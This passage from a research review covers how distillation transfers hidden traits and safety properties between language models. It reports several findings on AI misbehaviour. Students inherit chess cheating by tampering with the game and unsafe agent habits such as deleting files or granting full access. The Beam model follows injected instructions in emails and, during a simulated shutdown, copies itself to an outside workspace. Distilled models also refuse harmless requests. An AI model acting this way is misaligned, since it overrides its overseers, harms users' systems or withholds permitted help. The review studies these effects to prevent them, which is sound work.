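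Alignment also spread this way. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, all three methods brought them back close to the original model's level. This worked even on the harmful answers the researchers had used to misalign models. The repair was more complete than the damage had been, perhaps because the models had earlier had extensive safety training. This is encouraging for IDA, but the aligned teachers were restoring a recent state of the student, which may be easier than preserving alignment in a model that is gaining new abilities.

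Each student in these tests had one teacher, which the researchers had deliberately misaligned. In a merger, a flawed mathematics specialist would normally score only mathematics prompts, so the lower rates in that column are probably the better guide. The other specialists might dilute the flawed one's influence further.

### How much a shared origin matters

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that hidden transfer doesn't need a common starting point, although Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested that it does. The experiments used small Pythia and OLMo models, some of which differed only in their initial weights or in the order of their training data. As before, the teachers preferred a certain animal and wrote lists of numbers. Control students learned from numbers written by an ordinary model.

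| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
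| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce, but the effect is far weaker between different models. The medians understate this difference because they leave out the many students that failed to beat the controls. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined.

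In larger models, almost no misalignment transferred when the teacher and student came from different models. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on numbers generated by malicious teachers. When teacher and student came from the same model, the Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time, the Gemma student 8.2%, and the Llama student less than 1%. The rate stayed below 1% in all six pairings of different models, even though the researchers had picked the number lists that each student seemed most likely to respond to.

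In on-policy distillation, however, teachers from the student's own base model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues used the full-vocabulary loss, as DeepSeek does, and found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the outside teacher influenced the student more than a teacher from the student's own base model did.

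This may be partly because the channel isn't well hidden. The text never mentioned bears, but at each position the teacher could still give the word "bear" an unusually high probability, and the student trained to match that probability. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals, transfer fell sharply. In a similar test between two Pythia models of different sizes, it almost disappeared. Something else must cause the remaining transfer within a single model, although other words related to the animal may have remained in the loss.

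Using specialists with the same origin makes mergers stable, but with sampled text it also produces the strongest hidden transfer. A merger set up for stability may therefore be especially likely to pass on unwanted traits. This is an inference from separate experiments, and Tang and colleagues' on-policy results weaken it, since same-model pairs had no consistent advantage in transfer there. For the same reason, switching to unrelated teachers would be an unreliable safeguard, and it could also make the merger less successful.

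### What carries the trait

Some researchers have looked for the signal in the training data. One proposed explanation is token entanglement, in which raising the probability of certain numbers also raises the probability of an animal's name because the model's outputs for the two happen to be linked. Schrodi and colleagues later found that transfer continued without the linked numbers. They traced it to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Removing these positions from training eliminated the effect.

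Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied what changes inside the student. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift in the teacher's activations caused by an instruction to love an animal, and found that training shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference. When they undid the corresponding shift in a trained student, it lost more than half of its preference.

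This account predicts which preferences will spread. Across 16 animals, transfer was stronger where adding the vector directly had a stronger effect. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector had no effect in Qwen2.5-7B, and students didn't acquire the preference. The account also suggests why transfer between models is weak, since different models represent the same concept differently.

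The two explanations are compatible, because divergence tokens explain where the signal is in the data and steering vectors explain what the student learns from it. Liu and colleagues help connect them. They scored each number list by how much more likely it became under the teacher's special instruction than under neutral ones. The score barely predicted the effect of training on a single list, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. But when they grouped lists by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between the score and the student's movement towards the trait rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Many small effects in the same direction can therefore add up to a clear preference.

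The signal may take different forms in different models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers strongly reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano.

It is also unclear how much a trait's meaning affects what the student picks up. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as effectively a random network, so similar instructions, such as ones about lions and tigers, need not leave similar traces in the data. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to express both the teacher's trait and related ones. Testing a student only for the teacher's known trait could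 miss the related ones.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

A preference for owls is simple enough to produce with one sentence in a prompt. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested four more complicated traits in Qwen models. In each case, the student trained on filtered data unrelated to the trait.

| Trait | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
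|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a random neural network (share of variation explained) | Almost never answered in the required format | 38% | 92% |
| Counting letters (accuracy) | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Not reported | 23.5% | Trained to do so |
| Trying to cheat at computer chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |

The student that learned the French rule never answered in French when the prompt contained a man's name or no name. It had learned the condition as well as the behaviour, without seeing any names or French during training. In the chess task, the model plays an engine it can beat only by tampering with the game. Students picked up this cheating from lists of numbers their teacher had written. Students of the original model, or of a copy whose activations the researchers had shifted in a random direction, tried to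 cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

These results show that a single steering vector can't be the whole explanation. The best vector the researchers found raised letter-counting accuracy to only 48.8%. On the neural-network task, a vector did as well as the student on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones it explained 11% of the variation and the student explained 29%. The student learned this task only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens. Training on sampled words taught it only the answer format. The richer signal that makes distillation efficient can therefore also carry more unintended information.

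### Where the effect fails

Several groups have found that subliminal learning depends heavily on the setup. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but found it weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in 0.06% of answers after ordinary number training, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to prefer him. But Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals.

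Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute subliminal learning to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common training shortcut that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additions to them. The rank sets how complex those additions can be. A Qwen student of a teacher that favored wolves chose them 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

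The student's preference also depended on the wording around the question. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, and the student had trained with that prompt. Without it, the student at rank 32 chose wolves only 12.9% of the time. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by switching on the LoRA additions only at the word "Qwen". The student had in effect tied the preference to that word, which appeared in every training example.

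LoRA doesn't explain every case of transfer, since Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M while training all the weights. They also used plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought couldn't produce the effect. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, but the model readily acquired misalignment in experiments by Askin and colleagues, whose general prompts were much closer to the test questions than lists of numbers are. A model's failure to pick up a favourite animal from numbers is therefore weak evidence that it won't pick up other traits from other data.

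### Unsafe habits passed between agents

Models that act through software tools can also pick up habits that don't appear in their training data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to delete files and accounts. The teacher then carried out 400 safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers discarded any record that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe", and trained a student on the rest.

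The student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action like archiving it. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. In a simulation where the agent could investigate before acting and its actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's attempts ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

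Some of the increase in the first test came from distillation in general. Dang and colleagues showed this with a control teacher trained on the same tasks, but with reversible actions in place of destructive ones. The control teacher's influence vanished once agents could investigate before acting, but the deletion-prone teacher's influence remained.

The teacher had a second habit of giving everyone full access when it set who could read, change or run a file. The researchers rewrote every such command in its records to a stricter setting. In realistic tasks from the TerminalBench benchmark, the student still gave full access 7.7% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The effect was much smaller than in the simpler tests, but such a command can expose a real system.

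Filtering can itself skew the training data. In three runs, the filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the deletion-prone teacher's 400 records, but nearly all of the control teachers' records. The remaining records are an unrepresentative sample of that teacher's work, and an auditor who reads them one at a time can't see that.

### Ways to block hidden transfer

If developers know which trait they want to keep out, they can watch for it during training. Liu and colleagues measure how far the student has moved towards a given trait and add a penalty whenever that movement leaves a narrow range. In their Qwen student, this cut misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4% without reducing accuracy on the number task. A general KL penalty for departing from the original model achieved the same reduction but lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

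A general penalty works even against traits that nobody has identified. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) reduced the drawbacks of such a penalty with liminal training, which keeps the student close to the original model during the first pass through the data and then gradually lowers the penalty to zero. The table shows averages over five models trained on mathematics solutions from animal-loving teacher models.

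| Method | Rise in the animal's probability | Rise in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.3 points | 23.0 points |
| Liminal training | 0.9 | 22.2 |

Applying the penalty late worked less well, presumably because the student had already acquired the trait. Rewording the prompts in the training data often failed to stop transfer. Liminal training reduced the mathematics gain of at least one model, Llama-3-8B, from 34.8 points to 27.5.

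Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to find an unknown trait and remove it after training. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and compare how the parameters change. Different tasks require different skills, but the teacher's trait should push the parameters the same way every time. The method therefore looks for a direction *u* in which the average change is large compared with its variation:

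$$u\propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and *S* measures how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose a skill produces an average change of 5 with a variance of 10, and a trait produces an average change of 1 with a variance of 0.1. If the two vary independently, dividing by the variance gives the skill 0.5 and the trait 10, so the trait stands out. Developers can then exaggerate the resulting direction to see what it does. If the trait is a preference for an animal, the model starts mentioning that animal in answers on other subjects. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance.

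The method can miss a trait that affects some datasets much more than others, and Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences. All three defences were designed for students that learn from a teacher's text. On-policy distillation has no such text to filter or reword, so the most direct protection is to check the teacher's alignment before it scores anything.

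## Safeguards and limits that distillation keeps, weakens or removes

Developers want a student to inherit some properties besides skill, such as refusing harmful requests, resisting attacks and admitting ignorance. They may also want it not to inherit dangerous skills that the teacher has learned to suppress. A student can match its teacher on every test of ability and still differ from it in these respects.

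### Refusing harmful requests

In an early example, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models in 2025 on answers written by R1, its large reasoning model. This was off-policy distillation, intended to pass on R1's reasoning. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies as evidence that off-policy distillation from an aligned teacher can produce a less safe student.

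Developers can repair such a student by training it on examples of safe answers, but this often makes it worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this effect in R1's distilled students and in Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They used on-policy distillation with each model as its own teacher. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with an extra instruction that favours refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. The student answers without the instruction.

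To see where in an answer safety training matters, the researchers compared a safety-instructed teacher with the original model on 500 harmful requests. The two differed most in the first ten tokens and much less after about thirty. They also differed strongly on words like "Sure" and "Here", which tend to begin compliant answers. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token equally, so the first ten tokens of a 1,000-token answer make up 1% of the terms in the loss. On-policy distillation applies more of the correction to tokens where the two models disagree.

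The instruction has to make the teacher safer than the student. Fu and colleagues measured this with a flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which the instruction turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They trained three models with three instructions each, and the instructions' flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, instructions with higher flip rates led to less harmful students.

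The method balanced safety and reasoning better than fine-tuning on the model's own safe answers or on those of a 70-billion-parameter R1 student. The gains were largest in small models: 8.85 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student and 5.49 for the smallest Qwen3. These results show that R1's students can be made safer, but the experiment did not measure how much of R1's own safety distillation had passed on to them.

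A teacher instructed to be safe can also make its student unhelpful. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a constitution (a written set of safety principles) and distilled that teacher into Qwen3-VL-4B, an image and text model. The table's BeaverTails-V figures are win rates against the original model, so 50 means no change.

| Training | Safety, BeaverTails-V | Helpfulness, BeaverTails-V | Safety score, VLSBench |
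|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.6 |
| Constitution, reverse KL | 64.5 | 25.0 | 99.5 |
| Constitution, with forward KL added where the teacher is uncertain | 50.8 | 45.9 | 68.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 50.7 | 100.0 |

Wen and colleagues found that the constitution had made the teacher's answers shorter and more alike. Distilling with reverse KL, which trains the student to concentrate on the teacher's most likely answers, then narrowed the student's answers further. For example, when a user asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why experts condemn them, while the distilled model refused to help, then made general remarks about cruelty. Adding forward KL preserved more variety but lost most of the safety gain. Reinforcement learning did better on these measures, but on another benchmark its score for complying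 with safe requests fell from 95.0 to 51.8.

To solve this problem, the researchers first fine-tune the teacher on a mixture of cautious and informative answers, which they report improves both safety and helpfulness. Fu and colleagues may have avoided the problem by using a separate instruction for harmless prompts and an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. Refusal itself seems easy to pass on in both experiments, but the judgement of when to refuse is harder to pass on.

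### Safety that survives later training

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may stop doing so after fine-tuning on something unrelated. Safety pretraining is meant to make refusal more durable by building it in from the start. SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, is one example. Its developers scored web documents for risk before training on them, rewrote moderately unsafe ones as safe explanations, and turned the worst into refusals or educational articles.

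Shang and colleagues tested whether another model could inherit this durability. Their main student was SmolLM2, the ordinary counterpart of SafeLM. It continued prompts from the safety data while SafeLM scored its tokens, and it trained on instruction-following examples to stay useful. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on grade-school mathematics and measured how often it complied with harmful requests, averaged over four benchmarks.

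| Model | Harmful compliance before mathematics training | After | Average accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with ordinary safety training added | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| SmolLM2, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
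| SmolLM2, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

SafeLM's two students looked almost equally safe before the mathematics training. Afterwards, the off-policy student complied with harmful requests three times as often as the on-policy one, and slightly more often than a model that had never learned from SafeLM. A safety test at the end of distillation would not have shown this difference. The on-policy student also kept its general ability, although its teacher was much weaker.

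Shang and colleagues think on-policy training worked better because SafeLM could correct harmful text that the student itself tended to write. In support of this, the on-policy student's probabilities for several harmful words fell nearly as low as SafeLM's, and much lower than the off-policy student's. But the on-policy student was trained with a reverse KL loss and the off-policy student with a forward KL loss, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of whose text the student trained on.

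The benefit also extended to larger models from another family, but it was smaller. After the mathematics training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 11.6% of harmful requests if it had learned from SafeLM and 18.7% if it had received only ordinary safety training. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%. The Llama models split text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the researchers had to match up stretches of text before comparing probabilities. When they used a cruder method that paired tokens by position, the smaller Llama complied with 23.6% of harmful requests, more than it did without distillation.

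The student inherited some protection against accidental loss of safety, but much less of SafeLM's resistance to deliberate tampering. The researchers replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on a separate set of harmful questions. With 10% harmful data, the on-policy student complied 51.0% of the time and the ordinary safety-trained model 57.4%. With 20% or more, the student had no advantage over the ordinary model, while SafeLM complied only 23.2% of the time at 20%.

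### Removing a skill instead of hiding it

Unlearning aims to remove a skill or body of knowledge, such as how to make weapons, from a trained model. Most methods only suppress it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that distilling the suppressed model into a newly initialized network makes the skill much harder to recover.

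Their first experiment shows why good behaviour isn't enough. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and tried to remove its Korean. They also trained an oracle, a model of the same design that had seen only the English text. They then trained two students to imitate the oracle on both languages. One was the bilingual model itself, and the other started from random parameters.

Both students matched the oracle's outputs almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the fresh student took about as long as the oracle. The same thing happened with models meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

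Imitation training can change how a model behaves without erasing what its weights already contain. In simplified terms, a skill's strength is *wg*, where *w* is the stored knowledge and *g* is how strongly the model uses it. Imitation can remove the skill from the outputs by setting *g* to zero, and fine-tuning can restore it by raising *g* again. A newly initialized student has no useful *w*, and it can learn little of the skill from the outputs of a teacher in which the skill is suppressed, so an attacker has to teach it almost from scratch.

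In practice developers have no oracle, so Lee and colleagues made their teachers with three existing unlearning methods. One trains the model to predict the unwanted data badly, another makes its predictions on that data nearly uniform, and the third disrupts its internal activations. They then distilled each teacher into a randomly initialised network of the same design. In both the language and arithmetic tests, every distilled model resisted relearning better than its teacher, and some resisted it nearly as well as a model trained only on filtered data.

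The weakest result came from disrupting activations in the arithmetic test. That teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. The teacher trained towards uniform predictions solved 1.3% and 80%, respectively. A student is less likely to learn a skill if its teacher no longer shows it but still does everything else well.

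The drawback is the cost of training a new network. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues proposed a method called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model instead of discarding it and then repairs the damage by distillation. If *θ* stands for the suppressed model's parameters and *N* for random values like those of a new network, the student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N$$

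With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, for example, each of the student's parameters becomes 40% of its original value plus a small random amount. A larger *α* makes the unwanted skill harder to recover but requires more training to restore the student's other skills. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. Developers also had to label only about 0.01% of the original training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

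The benefits were less clear in a more realistic test, in which Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its general-knowledge score fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained it too little, since the distillation data amounted to 0.015% of the original training corpus.

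Shang and colleagues report a seemingly conflicting result, in which distillation suppressed an existing model's hazardous knowledge and further training barely restored it. The teacher was Deep Ignorance, whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, and the student was Zephyr-7B, which already had the knowledge. After training on grade-school mathematics, the distilled student's accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%. The same training raised the accuracy of a copy treated with the activation-disrupting method from 28.1% to 36.3%. But training on mathematics is a much gentler test than fine-tuning on the removed material, as Lee and colleagues did, so Zephyr may still hold knowledge that direct retraining could recover.

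The specialist mergers described earlier also start from existing weights. If the shared checkpoint contains a dangerous skill, a safety specialist can probably only teach the student to suppress it. Distilling into a fresh network would remove more of the skill and reduce the risk of subliminal learning, but it gives up the efficiency that makes these mergers attractive. The best opportunity is when a developer already plans to train a new, smaller model by distillation, because unlearning beforehand then adds little to the cost.

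### Robust teachers and fragile students

An image classifier is robust if small, deliberate changes to the pixels don't change its answer. Adversarial distillation trains a student to match a robust teacher's soft targets on altered images, with the aim of making the student robust too. Sometimes a more robust teacher produces a less robust student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace this to images on which the teacher is confident for reasons that the student can't learn.

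Sixty copies of a small network, trained with six robust training methods, all failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In a larger network, the number fell to 1,559, so the images aren't simply mislabelled or damaged. They seem to depend on features that a small network can't represent well enough to withstand an attack.

Lee and Chung analysed what happens to these images in a simplified problem with two classes. Let *s* be the student's score for the correct class and *t* the teacher's, and let *σ* convert a score into a probability. The derivative of the distillation loss is

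$$\frac{dL}{ds}=\sigma(s)-\sigma(t)$$

Suppose the student can't detect the relevant feature, so it gives the correct class a probability of 0.5. If the teacher also gives it 0.5, the derivative is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. If the teacher gives it 0.99, the derivative is −0.49, and every update pushes the student towards a higher probability, which it can reach only by memorising random details of that image. An attacker can then use those details to make the student misclassify new images.

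Experiments on real images support this explanation. Lee and Chung used five distillation methods to compare two robust teachers, one confident on the difficult images and one uncertain.

| Average student result | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy under a strong set of attacks | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Drop in robust accuracy from its peak during training | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |

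The students did about equally well on ordinary images, so the problem showed up only under attack. Across a wider group of teachers, more robust teachers tended to have less robust students. The teacher's uncertainty on images that a small reference model had failed to learn was a better predictor of the student's robustness. Developers can measure this uncertainty before distillation.

### Confidence and accuracy

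A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Lee and Chung measured robustness, not calibration, but their explanation suggests that a student may become overconfident if it copies a teacher's confidence without being able to use the teacher's reasons. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research that found a related problem in language models. When the teacher had extra information in its prompt, its student learned to express less uncertainty, became overconfident and did worse on unfamiliar problems.

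Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides more encouraging, though indirect, evidence. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that combines two teachers, an agentic expert and an alignment expert. The alignment expert supplied all the feedback on prompts meant to teach the model when to admit that it doesn't know. Reflection AI compared the three models on AA-Omniscience, an index that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives no penalty for declining to answer. The agentic expert scored 0.2, the alignment expert 10.7 and the merged student 11.3.

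The student therefore kept the alignment expert's advantage, even though most of its reasoning came from an expert that scored close to zero. But a model can raise this index by knowing more as well as by guessing less, so a direct test of calibration would need to compare confidence with accuracy in the teacher and the student on the same questions.

### Safety as one specialist among several

The Korean company Upstage treats safety as a separate specialism. Its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model with twelve teachers. Eight cover reasoning, coding and tool use, and the other four cover instruction following, human preferences, safety and abstention (declining to answer when that is the better choice).

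Upstage merged the teachers by MOPD and gave the student no additional reward. It reasoned that each teacher's probabilities already reflected its reinforcement learning, and that adding a reward would give the student something to exploit. Upstage accepted that the student would be less likely to surpass its teachers without that reward.

Upstage's evidence on safety is a blind comparison of its finished model, Solar Open 2, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation. Judges preferred Solar Open 2 on 44.1% of turns and DeepSeek's model on 26.6%, and Solar Open 2's lead was widest on alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage attributes this to its model's better grasp of Korean norms, including which requests count as harmful. The comparison provides little evidence about distillation, because it doesn't include the safety teacher or the student before merging.

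Reflection AI did track safety through Beam's training. It used human-written conversations in 15 categories of harm, and measured how often the model refused or redirected harmful requests and how often it answered harmless ones. Reinforcement learning raised the alignment expert's first score by 8.3% and lowered its second by 10.5%, in relative terms. Merging then lowered the first by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the final scores imply these approximate values for the earlier stages:

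| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment expert before reinforcement learning | About 86% | About 83% |
| Alignment expert after reinforcement learning | About 93% | About 74% |
| Merged student | 88.9% | 81.5% |

On these figures, merging undid more than half of the gain in refusals and most of the loss in helpfulness. The share of harmful requests that got through rose from about 7% to 11%. Reflection AI saw the same pattern in successive versions of the model, so it is unlikely to be chance. The student may have copied the alignment expert imperfectly, or the agentic expert may have made it more likely to answer. The published changes don't distinguish between these causes.

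Even so, the merged student refused or redirected more harmful requests than any of the other open-weight models in the comparison. The harder question is whether it is equally careful when it acts through tools, because the subject of a prompt largely determined which expert taught it:

| Type of prompt | Agentic expert's share | Alignment expert's share |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, terminal tasks and web search | 100% | 0% |
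| Mixed tool use | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following | 50% | 50% |
| Safety and conversation | 0% | 100% |

This division still covers some agentic safety, because the alignment expert's safety training included dangerous tool calls and instructions hidden in documents. But during ordinary coding tasks, the student received no feedback from the expert that had learned when to stop.

Beam's results on agentic tasks are mixed. In one test, Beam had to continue a fixed record of an agent's work that had reached an unsafe decision, and it never took the unsafe action. In a harder test, another model played a user who began with a legitimate request and then pursued a harmful goal over up to 15 turns. Beam went along with the harmful goal in 14.5% of trials, and five of the twelve other models did better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best, at 4.4%. It had refused fewer harmful requests than Beam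 in every category of the conversation test, so refusing well in conversation evidently doesn't guarantee restraint when using tools.

Two other evaluations support the same conclusion. When tool outputs such as emails contained hidden instructions from an attacker, Beam carried them out in 3.1% of attempts on one benchmark and 3.6% on another, and five models did better on both. A short warning in Beam's prompt reduced the rates to 0.3% and zero. In a simulated shutdown, Beam sometimes began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish its task. It typically acknowledged in its reasoning that this was not allowed. Reflection AI concluded that the copying was aimed at completing the task rather than at self-preservation, but safety training should still have prevented it.

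These results can't show that routing caused the weaknesses, because there are no matching scores for the alignment expert. Habits can also spread from one kind of task to another without routing. When Reflection AI trained the alignment expert on customer-service tasks that required follow-up questions, the expert began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation.

Reflection AI tested for what it calls split-braining, in which the student imitates different teachers depending on cues in the prompt. When difficult reasoning problems were placed inside conversational prompts, the student still reasoned well. However, models sometimes ignored small changes to these prompts, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert. A more informative safety test would be to put a harmful request inside a task that looks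 like routine coding, then compare the merged student's response with the alignment expert's.
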